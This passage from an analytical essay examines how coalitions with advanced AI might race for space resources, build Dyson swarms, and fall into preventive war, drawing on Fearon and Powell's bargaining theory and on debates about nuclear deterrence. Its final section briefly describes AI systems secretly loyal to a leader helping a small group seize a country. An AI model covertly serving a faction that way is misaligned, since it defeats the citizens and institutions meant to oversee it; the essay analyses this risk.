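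On Earth, waste heat would soon become a problem for such growth. People now use about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. After six annual doublings, they would release about 2.5 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, close to the net warming effect of all human pollution so far. Solar panels avoid much of this problem, since the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but they take up land. Binder doesn't regard raw materials as a hard barrier, though a shortage of one ingredient in chips or engines could still delay everything else. Excess heat and limited land both give a fast-growing economy reasons to move into space.

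### Taking what nobody owns

Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. In his Forethought essay, Davidson also argued that a country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms could use that lead to claim the rest. It would then hold more than 99.9% of the Solar System's resources and could plausibly secure everything beyond the Solar System too.

How much this adds to an existing lead depends on how countries divide the new resources. If each country's share matches its present share of world output, a country with 60% of output gets 60% of the Sun's energy, and its lead stays the same. Even then, a lead that would otherwise have faded can become permanent. Davidson imagines that the United States has reached 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Without resources from space, it eventually runs out of things to invent and stops growing, and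 the other countries catch up. If it claims 90% of the Solar System first, the others together can match its technology and still have only a ninth of its resources.

In a winner-takes-all contest, the country with 60% of output might instead end up with more than 90% of the Solar System. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle it. He notes that the other countries would have good reason to resist if they saw it coming, unless the leading country could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

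Dividing space in proportion to economic size would still give some countries a reason to hurry. A coalition that expects its share of world output to shrink will want to divide space now, while one that expects its share to grow will want to wait. So two rivals might both accept proportional shares and still quarrel bitterly over when to divide space.

A winner-takes-all contest would be more likely if one side controlled access to space, which at present depends on cheap rockets. Forethought calculated that data centres in orbit could match the cost of those on the ground if the price of launching a kilogram fell from about $1,500 to $100. The only vehicle on course to reach that price in the next few years is Starship, made by the American company SpaceX, whose nearest competitors seem to be three to five years behind. SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data centre satellites.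 China has 12 computing satellites working in orbit, and Google plans its own, called Project Suncatcher. Forethought doubted that orbit would hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030, unless AI itself transformed the economy first. A lead of three to five years is modest at today's pace of growth, but it could be enormous if industry in space doubled every few months.

Governments already think it matters who reaches places in space first. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* (2026) describes a $20 billion American plan for a permanent Moon base, explicitly intended to beat China there. Both countries are interested in the lunar south pole, which probably has water ice. The first to arrive could influence later access and the use of resources, though the Moon's ice is a very small resource compared with the Sun.

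### How fast somebody could collect the Sun's energy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly an automated industry could dismantle Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread through the universe, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. Their paper wasn't about rival coalitions, but their figures have become a starting point for arguments about races in space.

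Their industry begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The system turns a third of the sunlight into useful energy and uses a tenth of that energy to launch material off the planet. Half the material is suitable for making collectors, and turning it into working collectors in orbit takes five years. On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in a year to make well over 100 more square kilometres. The swarm grows in large jumps every five years, which gradually merge into smooth exponential growth. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years.

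The 31 years begin only when machines can do all this without people. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does, including building things that copy themselves, and that machines can take over any task. They thought such technology plausible within the next few millennia, a much weaker claim than that it will follow soon after AGI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites their work as a striking example of how to reason about distant technology, but says that almost nobody has asked how long a given number of AI workers with given abilities would need to develop a Dyson swarm or an interstellar probe. So there is very little research behind the common claim that abundant AI labour would produce these things within a few years.

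### Three chances to take control

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, uses the Mercury calculation in a theory of when somebody might seize control of humanity's future. In his first stage, one actor might gain control of Earth through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody does, somebody might gain control of the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen either, the contest moves to the galaxy. Stone guesses that about 70% of the long-term future depends on the first stage, 30% on the second, and almost none on the third. He doesn't derive these numbers, so they mainly show where he thinks people should pay attention.

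Stone expects construction of a swarm to start between 2035 and 2060, depending on when transformative AI arrives, and to take 20 to 60 years. When a reader challenged this range, he replied that it came from his own unfinished changes to Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and that readers should treat it as his subjective opinion.

Stone's main argument is that starting first brings a large advantage. In one projection, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. He also calculates that the first mover's original collectors would multiply about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five, so the cost of catching up depends heavily on how soon a rival notices. If a company or country spent $500 million to begin and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it. A major government could afford that, since it is only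 twice the price of the American Moon base plan, but Stone suspects that building and launching the equipment might take too long. After another four years at the same pace, catching up would cost $3.2 trillion.

Stone thinks the first mover might hide its project, perhaps by disguising it as an asteroid mine or working on the far side of the Sun. He puts the chance that anyone could do this at only about 20%, and doesn't think the secret would last long. Basic physics supports his doubt, because collectors have to shed waste heat, so a large swarm would glow in infrared light however thin and dark its panels were. The first mover could also shade a rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun. Halving the distance from the Sun cuts the area needed to block the same light to a quarter, but each square metre then receives four times as much heat, so the heat that materials can withstand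 limits how close anyone can build.

Stone mistakenly writes that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of that reach Earth. With collectors that are one-third efficient, as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, a complete swarm would produce about 730 million times as much energy as Earth receives, and 0.1% of one about 730,000 times as much. He seems to have given the figure for the whole swarm. If he meant the energy people use today, his figure is too low, because 0.1% of a swarm would produce about six billion times that amount. The mistake doesn't hurt his argument, since any of these quantities would dwarf an economy confined to Earth.

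He also says that 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to a full one, which is about right if he means time. Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings, and the first 45 bring it to about 0.1%. If every doubling takes equally long, those 45 take up 82% of the time. A rival that waits until the swarm is easy to see may therefore start after most of the building time has passed.

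### Does the contest get that far?

Davidson doubted that Stone's second stage adds much. He replied that the economy on Earth can still grow by so many orders of magnitude that one side might gain a decisive advantage before anybody goes into space. A rough calculation supports him. The sunlight that reaches Earth amounts to about 8,500 times present human energy use, or thirteen doublings. If two coalitions started at the same size, and one completed thirteen doublings while the other grew at half the speed and completed six and a half, the first would be about 90 times as large. Limits on heat and land would stop this growth somewhat earlier, but the gap could be overwhelming well before then.

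Kokotajlo agreed with Stone that Dyson swarms matter, and thought they might be built much faster. Ignoring the problem of waste heat, a billion-kilogram industry that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years. But he thought Stone was wrong to treat the swarm as a separate race, because machines that can build a swarm in space can also multiply on Earth, so everyone who has them will already be growing as fast as possible. Because a year's delay would be decisive, no coalition with the technology would accept one.

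Stone answered that a weaker country might still win by turning to space early while the leader was building up its economy on Earth. The weaker country might already have mines and factories in orbit, or make an investment that others thought too expensive. This is possible, but a leader with automated industry would have to overlook an obvious threat for long enough to lose its advantage. Another critic objected that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and compared those now working on it to medieval blacksmiths planning a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. This makes a secret grab in the near future less plausible, but it is a much weaker objection to Karnofsky's scenario, in which the coalitions already have very advanced technology.

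### Leaving the Solar System

Stone considers the Solar System much more important than the stars because whoever controls the Sun's energy can also control access to the stars. He compares one group that sends a probe straight to Alpha Centauri with a second that builds a swarm in the Solar System. The probe might take a century to arrive, during which the second group could interfere with the lasers that propel it, or cut them off before they can slow it down, so that it flies past its target. The second group could also launch far more probes.

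Armstrong and Sandberg describe a 15-tonne fusion-powered probe that travels at 80% of the speed of light. Launching one would take nearly three times the energy humanity now uses in a year. A complete Dyson swarm would collect that much in a tiny fraction of a second.

Their paper's title refers to the energy needed to send such probes to every galaxy within reach. A fixed launcher accelerates the probes, so they need rockets only to slow down. The table shows how long a complete swarm would have to devote all its energy to the launches, depending on the probe's rocket and the weight of its self-copying machine.

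| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Energy needed with a 30-gram machine | Energy needed with a 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six-hour estimate assumes a machine that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this partly by comparison with a small acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. A detailed design published in 1980 is nearly 17 million times heavier, so the launch energy is uncertain by about that factor. With the heavier machine, the six hours could become thousands of years, which is still short on a cosmic scale but would matter a great deal to two coalitions in a race. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that their weakest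 assumptions concerned rocket efficiency and dust between the galaxies. Ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to go beyond the nearest galaxies. Reaching the stars of our own galaxy requires much less speed, so a contest over them depends less on these assumptions.

They also explain why a civilisation might expand even if it wanted nothing from the universe. It might worry that others would take the resources and use them against it. Since the others would have the same worry, Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first". They add that a government might send out probes merely to stop its own dissidents from escaping. "Always" goes too far, because seizing resources could also frighten a rival into attacking. But the reasoning also applies to coalitions on Earth, and it shows how two cautious groups could end up in a scramble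 that neither wanted.

Beyond the Solar System, however, a fast probe can matter more than an early start. A probe that leaves ten years late but travels at 80% of the speed of light will overtake one travelling at 50% after about 13 light-years, a short distance in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across, and will reach everything beyond that point first. A coalition might therefore do better to spend another decade improving its probes, provided its rival doesn't take over the Sun in the meantime. Olson (2014) likens expanding civilisations to bubbles that grow until they fill the universe. Bubbles that start far apart can each claim the space around them, but rivals from the same star start from the same point, so the faster bubble can surround the slower one.

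### Attack and defence between stars

Arriving first is worth little if a stronger rival can take the system away later. Whether a rival can do so depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the amount of resources an attacker needs to overcome a given amount of defence. Stone estimates that the balance between two star systems with Dyson swarms is about 1 to 5 in favour of defence, and perhaps as much as 1 to 20. At 1 to 5, a system could hold off an equal rival's entire output with a fifth of its own.

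Distance accounts for most of the defender's advantage. The defender has its star and its materials close by, while the attacker has to send energy or weapons across light-years. A cloud of debris around the system could absorb the first shots and warn of the rest, giving the defender time to move its collectors or throw dust in the way. From 100 light-years away, the attacker would see the defences as they were a century earlier, and after its weapons arrived it would have to wait another century to learn whether they had worked. Meanwhile the defender could replace its collectors, perhaps with fewer resources than the attacker used to destroy them. To gain anything, the attacker would also have to occupy the system and hold it against any ships that had been waiting outside.

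Stone's ratio is a guess, since he doesn't calculate what the weapons or defences would require. He also assumes that the two sides are fighting over a star's energy. Inhabited planets are much easier to destroy. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculated that a one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half that of all the world's nuclear weapons. He roughly estimated that a telescope like Hubble might spot a large probe approaching at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

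Korhonen still expected wars between stars to be rare, because an attacker would have to fear revenge. To avoid it, the attacker must find every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid alarming anyone else who might attack it. If the attacker is 95% sure of achieving each of these, and the four are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. At 90%, it is about 34%. A few survivors could rebuild over several centuries, and other colonies might decide that the attacker was too dangerous to leave alone.

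He was mainly thinking of alien civilisations hundreds of light-years apart, although he extended the argument to colonies and their home worlds. Human coalitions would know much more about each other, and their first colonies might be only a few light-years apart, so an attacker's information would be more up to date. Within the Solar System, signals take hours at most, so most of the protection from distance disappears. A struggle over the Sun could therefore be much more violent than later struggles between groups at different stars.

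New settlements would also be weak at first. A probe that has just arrived has no debris cloud, no warning system and hardly any industry. Stone thinks a second group might arrive within a few years, when fighting between spacecraft would still favour the attacker. He guesses that building a basic swarm would take about 20 years. If so, reaching a star a year before a rival might achieve little, but a lead of 20 years could secure it for good.

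Strong defence makes war less likely once both sides have fortified their star systems, because neither has much to gain from attacking the other. But it also gives each side more reason to rush before the fortifications go up, because the original division of territory will be hard to change by force. If attackers had the advantage, the first to arrive could later lose everything, and a coalition might do better to build up its strength at home than to hurry to distant stars.

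The later peace would also depend on star systems being divided fairly evenly. At Stone's ratio of 1 to 5, a coalition with 60 systems could overwhelm a rival with ten, even if the rival spent its whole output on defence, because the coalition could use six systems against each of the rival's.

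## Why fear of falling behind could lead to attack

A coalition that expects a rival to outgrow it could attack while the two are still roughly equal. But it is hard to explain why anyone would choose war, because the two sides could agree beforehand on whatever division of resources it would produce and save the lives and wealth that fighting would destroy. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war.

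Suppose two coalitions are equally likely to win a war over a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each can expect 0.4 from a war, which is half the prize minus the loss from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any deal that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize.

Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon set these cases aside and asked why rational leaders who consider all the losses of war might still fight. He found two reasons convincing. First, leaders may have an incentive to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength, so the two sides can't find a deal that suits both. Second, they may face a commitment problem, where both sides would prefer a bargain to war but one can't guarantee that it will keep the bargain once it is stronger. He was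 less convinced that wars happen because some prizes are impossible to divide, since states can usually compensate each other or take turns.

### The commitment problem

The commitment problem is easiest to see in a preventive attack, which one state makes to stop another from becoming stronger later. Suppose the two coalitions are bargaining over resources worth 1 in total, a tenth of which comes this year and the rest later. The coalitions are evenly matched today, but one of them expects to decline. If it fights now, it can expect 0.4, as before.

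Its rival wants to avoid a war while it is still relatively weak, so it makes the best offer it can. It can hand over everything produced this year, which is worth 0.1. It can also promise a generous share of later years, but by then it will be the stronger side, and it will keep the promise only if that suits it better than fighting. Suppose the declining coalition's chance of winning will have dropped to 0.1. The rival could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the later resources from a war, so it will never settle for less than 0.8, and the declining coalition can count on 0.2 at most. The best peace it can hope for is worth

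0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

This is less than the 0.4 it expects from fighting, so it attacks. The rival ends up much worse off, with 0.4 from war instead of the 0.72 it would have had from peace. The rival would give up another 0.12 or more to prevent the attack, but it can't convince anyone that it will still do so once it is strong.

If the declining coalition's chance of winning falls only to 0.4, the rival could expect a war to gain it only half of the later resources. The declining coalition can keep the other half, so peace is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Attacking now and keeping the peace are equally good for the declining coalition when its chance falls to about 0.23.

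| Declining coalition's later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.1, reached in four yearly steps | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The last row shows why the speed of the shift matters so much. Suppose each year brings a tenth of the remaining value, and the coalition's chance drops by 0.1 a year instead of all at once. For four years, the rival is still weak enough to need peace, and it can give the coalition everything produced in that time. Those years are worth about 0.34 to the coalition, and a fifth of the rest adds 0.13. The coalition ends up just as weak as in the row above, but it has no reason to attack.

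Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave the general rule. Bargaining must fail if

δ·M₁(next) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

B is the total value, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining coalitions could each secure by fighting, and δ is the weight of the future, here 0.9. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus that remains after each coalition receives as much as it could get from a war. In the example, the surplus is 0.2. The shift is 0.32 if the declining coalition's chance drops to 0.1, and 0.05 if it drops to 0.4.

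Advanced technology could make the left side large. If a rival's workforce doubles every month, the balance of power can change completely before diplomats finish a round of talks or hand over any compensation. A contest over the Solar System also puts nearly all of the value in the future, so giving up this year's output hardly helps. When the present counts for almost nothing, the declining coalition in the example attacks if its chance of winning will fall below 0.3, rather than below 0.23.

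A higher cost of war weakens the motive to attack. If a war would cost each side more than about 0.21 of the total, attacking would be worse than peace even for a coalition whose chance of winning will drop to zero. But this is only because a later war would also be costly for the rival, which would rather make concessions. A rival with a decisive strategic advantage might win later at hardly any cost and take everything. The best peace would then be worth 0.1 to the threatened coalition, and attacking today would be better unless it cost the coalition more than 0.4. A coalition that expects a rival to gain such an advantage therefore has a much stronger motive to attack than one that expects only to become second best.

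A declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack it. As Fearon pointed out, it fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it could have used its control of oil to extract concessions. Fearon also quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is sweeping, but if even a weaker version is true, fear of decline has probably helped start real wars.

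### When the prize is also a source of strength

Bargaining is harder when the thing in dispute makes its owner stronger. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up a fortified border has to negotiate from a weaker position next time, and may have to give up more. Most of what rivals would divide after an explosion in productivity would also make its owner stronger. Asteroids, solar collectors and chip factories are valuable partly because they can be used to make more machines and weapons.

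A concession can lead to war if it greatly changes the odds of winning one, but a series of small concessions need not. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single concession has to shift the odds by about 25 percentage points before fighting becomes certain. Dividing asteroids one by one probably wouldn't do that, but giving a rival control of the only cheap route into orbit might.

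Powell also described a motive for war that can arise even when no one is losing power. A state has to pay for its defence every year, and it may prefer one war that removes the threat to paying for deterrence forever. Stone guessed that a fortified star system would spend a fifth of its output on defence. A coalition might choose war over spending even that much for as long as its rival exists, if it thinks it has a good chance of winning.

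In principle, rivals could remove this motive for attack by agreeing to grow at the same speed, so that neither fell behind. But each would have to check that the other was keeping the agreement, and a coalition that cheated for a few months might gain such a lead that its rival could no longer enforce it.

### Fear of a surprise attack

States may also attack because whoever strikes first is more likely to win. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Expecting to deal with each other again doesn't deter them, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate by refusing to cooperate later.

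Suppose each coalition has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35% chance if it waits for the other to attack. With the same costs as before, each must receive at least 0.55 of the prize to make peace as attractive as a surprise attack. Together they need 1.1, but the prize is only 1, so no split can satisfy both. If the chances are instead 55% and 45%, each needs only 0.45 and peace is possible. Powell showed that this is another case of the commitment problem. A coalition that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival.

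The economist Thomas Schelling described how such fears could reinforce each other, which he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". One side doesn't want to attack, but worries that the other might. The other side sees this worry and concludes that it should attack first, which justifies the first side's worry. Powell later argued that fully rational adversaries wouldn't fall into this spiral, and Fearon thought that two states should be able to avoid war by talking if each would attack only when it expected the other to. Both objections are weaker when leaders have only minutes to decide, or when they have handed some decisions to machines.

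There is only limited historical evidence that this fear can cause a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed that attacking first brought a great advantage, but they had kept the peace for years with the same weapons, and they became concerned about the advantage only late in the crisis. Fearon concludes, more modestly, that first-strike advantages leave less room for a deal, which makes any other dispute more dangerous.

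### Uncertainty about who is stronger

When one state makes itself safer, it often makes another feel less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A coalition might build ten thousand factories because it fears its neighbour, but the neighbour sees only that the factories could make weapons. Fearon cautions that this can explain an arms race without explaining a war, since two frightened states still have strong reasons to look for a deal. They are much less likely to find one if they disagree about their relative strength. If both coalitions believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each will refuse a share of less than 0.6, so no division can satisfy both.

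Telling the other side the truth about your strength may not prevent a war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. The Japanese knew their forces were better than that, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to succeed. The two countries went to war even though Japan was willing to compromise if Russia would do the same.

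Comparing strength could be even harder with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of it are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computer systems. Two sides could therefore go to war, each believing it would probably win.

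Hidden break-ins could also make leaders more cautious. If each side suspects that an enemy has tampered with its systems, neither can be sure that a complicated attack will work. In a more recent essay, Fearon calls this a mild force for peace, provided that both sides are about equally exposed.

### Whether clarity would help

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND, contains differing views on when the danger is greatest. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI may be more dangerous than its arrival, because each state assumes the worst while it doesn't know how close its rivals are or what they intend. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Countries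 would have less time to make a fatal mistake if they moved through the period quickly and let each other see roughly how far they had got. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to predict how an enemy would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

Kreps acknowledges that developers might instead produce a patchwork of secret, unreliable systems that are almost AGI, and that leaders might trust a flawed forecast too much. She also acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could suffer if its rival hides its own. Her argument assumes that governments and leading companies can at least see each other's test results and the scale of their training. They can only partly do so now, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

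Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed of the race is itself the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety. The theory of commitment problems suggests a different difficulty for Kreps. In the worked example, both coalitions know exactly how strong they are and will become, and they still fight. Better information could even hasten an attack by showing the weaker side how little time it has left. Similarly, in Powell's account of the 1930s, the more Britain learned about what Hitler wanted, the more certain it became that it would rather fight than give it to him.

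However, Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that gives Kreps some support. They argue that the largest and fastest shifts in power usually come from a state's decision to arm, for example by starting a nuclear programme, rather than from economic growth. If other states can see the programme, they can threaten to attack it, and the state may decide not to start. If the state can hide the programme, others may attack on suspicion alone, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

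So openness helps most when a rival can still call off whatever would make it stronger. It helps much less when the rival is gaining power because its economy is already growing on its own, since no coalition would shrink its economy to reassure a neighbour. Kreps's argument is therefore stronger for the years before AGI than for a world in which several coalitions have the technology and are growing at different speeds.

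### Whether governments would really attack

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would go to war over AI. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and many policymakers think of it as science fiction. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could destroy a rival's AI programme. Bombing its data centres might do more damage, but the United States and China, the two leading countries, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

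*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, raises further practical problems. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too poor to justify a war, and no obvious milestone marks when to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is less sure that the intelligence would be poor. It argues that American projects probably can't stop China from following their technical progress. But it also says that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might see the evidence without being alarmed.

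Disbelief may be the least durable of these protections. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if a government could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. That government might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status Washington and Beijing already dispute. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war that neither government would have started over AI alone.

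The most direct study of the question is a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It examines three scenarios for a preventive war and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

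This fits the theory, since the declining side in a commitment problem can be the leader. A country that has AGI while its rival doesn't may be as far ahead as it will ever be, and if the rival will have the same technology in a year, the leader is about to lose its advantage. The leader also has the best weapons for an attack. The finding is particularly relevant to adversarial technological maturity, which may begin just as a second coalition catches up. According to Burdette and Demelash, a leader about to lose its lead may be more dangerous than a laggard like the attacker in *The Manhattan Trap*.

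In their analysis, four things affect the risk: the kind of shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, according to the final version of the study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*. They rise further if leaders also expect fast change and a lasting advantage for the first country to adopt AGI. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states have time to catch up and less reason to panic.

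Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that explaining to leaders how powerful AI could become might make them more likely to attack. RAND found a little evidence of this kind of effect in exercises where participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. People in an exercise know that nobody will die, so the results are better evidence of how beliefs affect recommendations than of what a president would do.

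Disbelief in the technology's power and the lack of a visible threat are two reasons to doubt that a war would start today. Neither would apply in Karnofsky's scenario, because the coalitions would have seen what the technology can do. That would leave fear of retaliation to prevent an attack, and the strength of that fear depends on whether nuclear deterrents survive.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

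In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon concludes that explosive growth wouldn't give a country the power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, even by the United States. To conquer such a rival, a country would need either a first strike that destroys all of the rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

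He thinks superintelligence is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at the same time. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy them all only about 13% of the time. Even at 99.9%, it would fail nearly one time in five. The attacker couldn't rehearse the operation under real conditions, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate of success. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by coin toss, which the attacker would lack the information to predict.

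A missile shield would have similar trouble with large numbers of decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if the shield worked, a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could bypass missile defences.

If Fearon is right, falling behind is much less frightening. A coalition with a secure deterrent can make any future war devastating for its rival, however rich the rival becomes, so it can expect tolerable terms and has little reason to attack now. He therefore thinks the military case for racing or preventive strikes is weak, and worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He does not rule out nuclear war. In his view, nuclear weapons turn a conflict between great powers from a contest of strength into a contest over which side will accept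 the greater risk of catastrophe. A coalition that expected permanent subjugation might accept a very high risk.

Fearon also accepts that AI could weaken existing deterrents for a while. States would respond by adding weapons and changing how they operate them, which would create its own dangers. Rendall and colleagues mention that a weaker state losing ground might automate the decision to launch, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a system could make retaliation more certain, but a false alarm might then start a war.

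Their broader objection is that leaders may act on a mistaken fear. A government that believes its enemy is about to neutralise its weapons may launch them in a crisis, even if they were never at risk. Karl Mueller similarly argues in the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Fearon partly agrees, since he thinks a first strike is more likely to come from mutual fear in a severe crisis than from a calm decision to attempt one. Rendall and colleagues also reject his doubts about whether superintelligence is a useful concept. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

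Fearon's argument is strongest for countries on Earth in the fairly near future, and two of its assumptions are weaker in Karnofsky's scenario. A nuclear deterrent protects a country's own territory, but it doesn't secure a share of anything else. North Korea, for example, is safe from invasion but still poor. A coalition could keep all its warheads and still see its rival take nearly all of the Solar System, because a threat to destroy cities over one more asteroid would not be believable. By the time the losses became intolerable, the rival might be far too strong to stop.

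The deterrent also depends on the enemy having something precious that it can't move. Digital people could keep copies of themselves on several planets, so a coalition made up mostly of them might survive the destruction of every city on Earth. Weapons would presumably improve too, and a rival could aim them at the copies. But this new balance might be less stable than the old one, and a coalition that finished its backups first would, for a time, have much less to fear from a war.

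### How smaller wars could feed a large one

A great-power war could also grow out of a smaller one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, describes three ways this might happen as AI improves. Great powers could join opposite sides of a local conflict and escalate from there. Many small wars could together spread disinformation, break up alliances and destroy trust. Armies could also test AI weapons in small wars, which would speed up an arms race. In 2024 the world had 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most in any year since records began in 1946.

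The analysis breaks the direct route into steps, multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers get involved, that their involvement escalates, and that nobody defuses the crisis. The last step can matter a great deal. If diplomats defuse 98 out of 100 such crises and AI reduces that to 96, twice as many crises turn into great-power wars.

No proxy conflict in the Cold War led to a war between the superpowers. The study attributes this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, rather than to low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly, and could quietly restrain the groups they were arming or deny any connection with them. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could remove some of these safeguards. Six outside states are involved in Sudan, where Russian and American naval forces operate close to each other. Opposing great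 powers now back India and Pakistan for the first time.

The study concludes that more small wars would probably raise the risk of great-power war, but it doesn't estimate by how much, or how large that risk is to begin with. It therefore can't show whether small wars are a major or minor cause. It also doesn't model how the three routes interact. They might reinforce one another, or the analysis might count the same cause more than once, particularly the spread of AI to new groups. The study assumes that smaller states and armed groups will get highly capable AI. If they don't, or if AI turns out to be good at managing crises, the effect could be much weaker.

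## What a hostile contest could leave behind

After the Second World War, people rebuilt their cities within a few decades, and several of the defeated countries became rich. The winner of a contest between coalitions with very advanced technology might be able to prevent such a recovery. Even without a winner, the contest could gradually change what kinds of minds exist and what they want.

### Permanent rule by one person or regime

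One regime could end up ruling everyone if its coalition outgrew or defeated all the others. The contest could also concentrate power inside the winning coalition, because a government that fears attack has good reasons to keep its strongest AI secret and let only a few people command it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), describes how a small group like this could seize a country. The AI systems might be loyal to a leader instead of the state, perhaps secretly, or the group might have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking and weapons design. MacAskill doesn't want even a democracy to dominate the world, because it could become an autocracy once its government no longer needed people as workers or soldiers.

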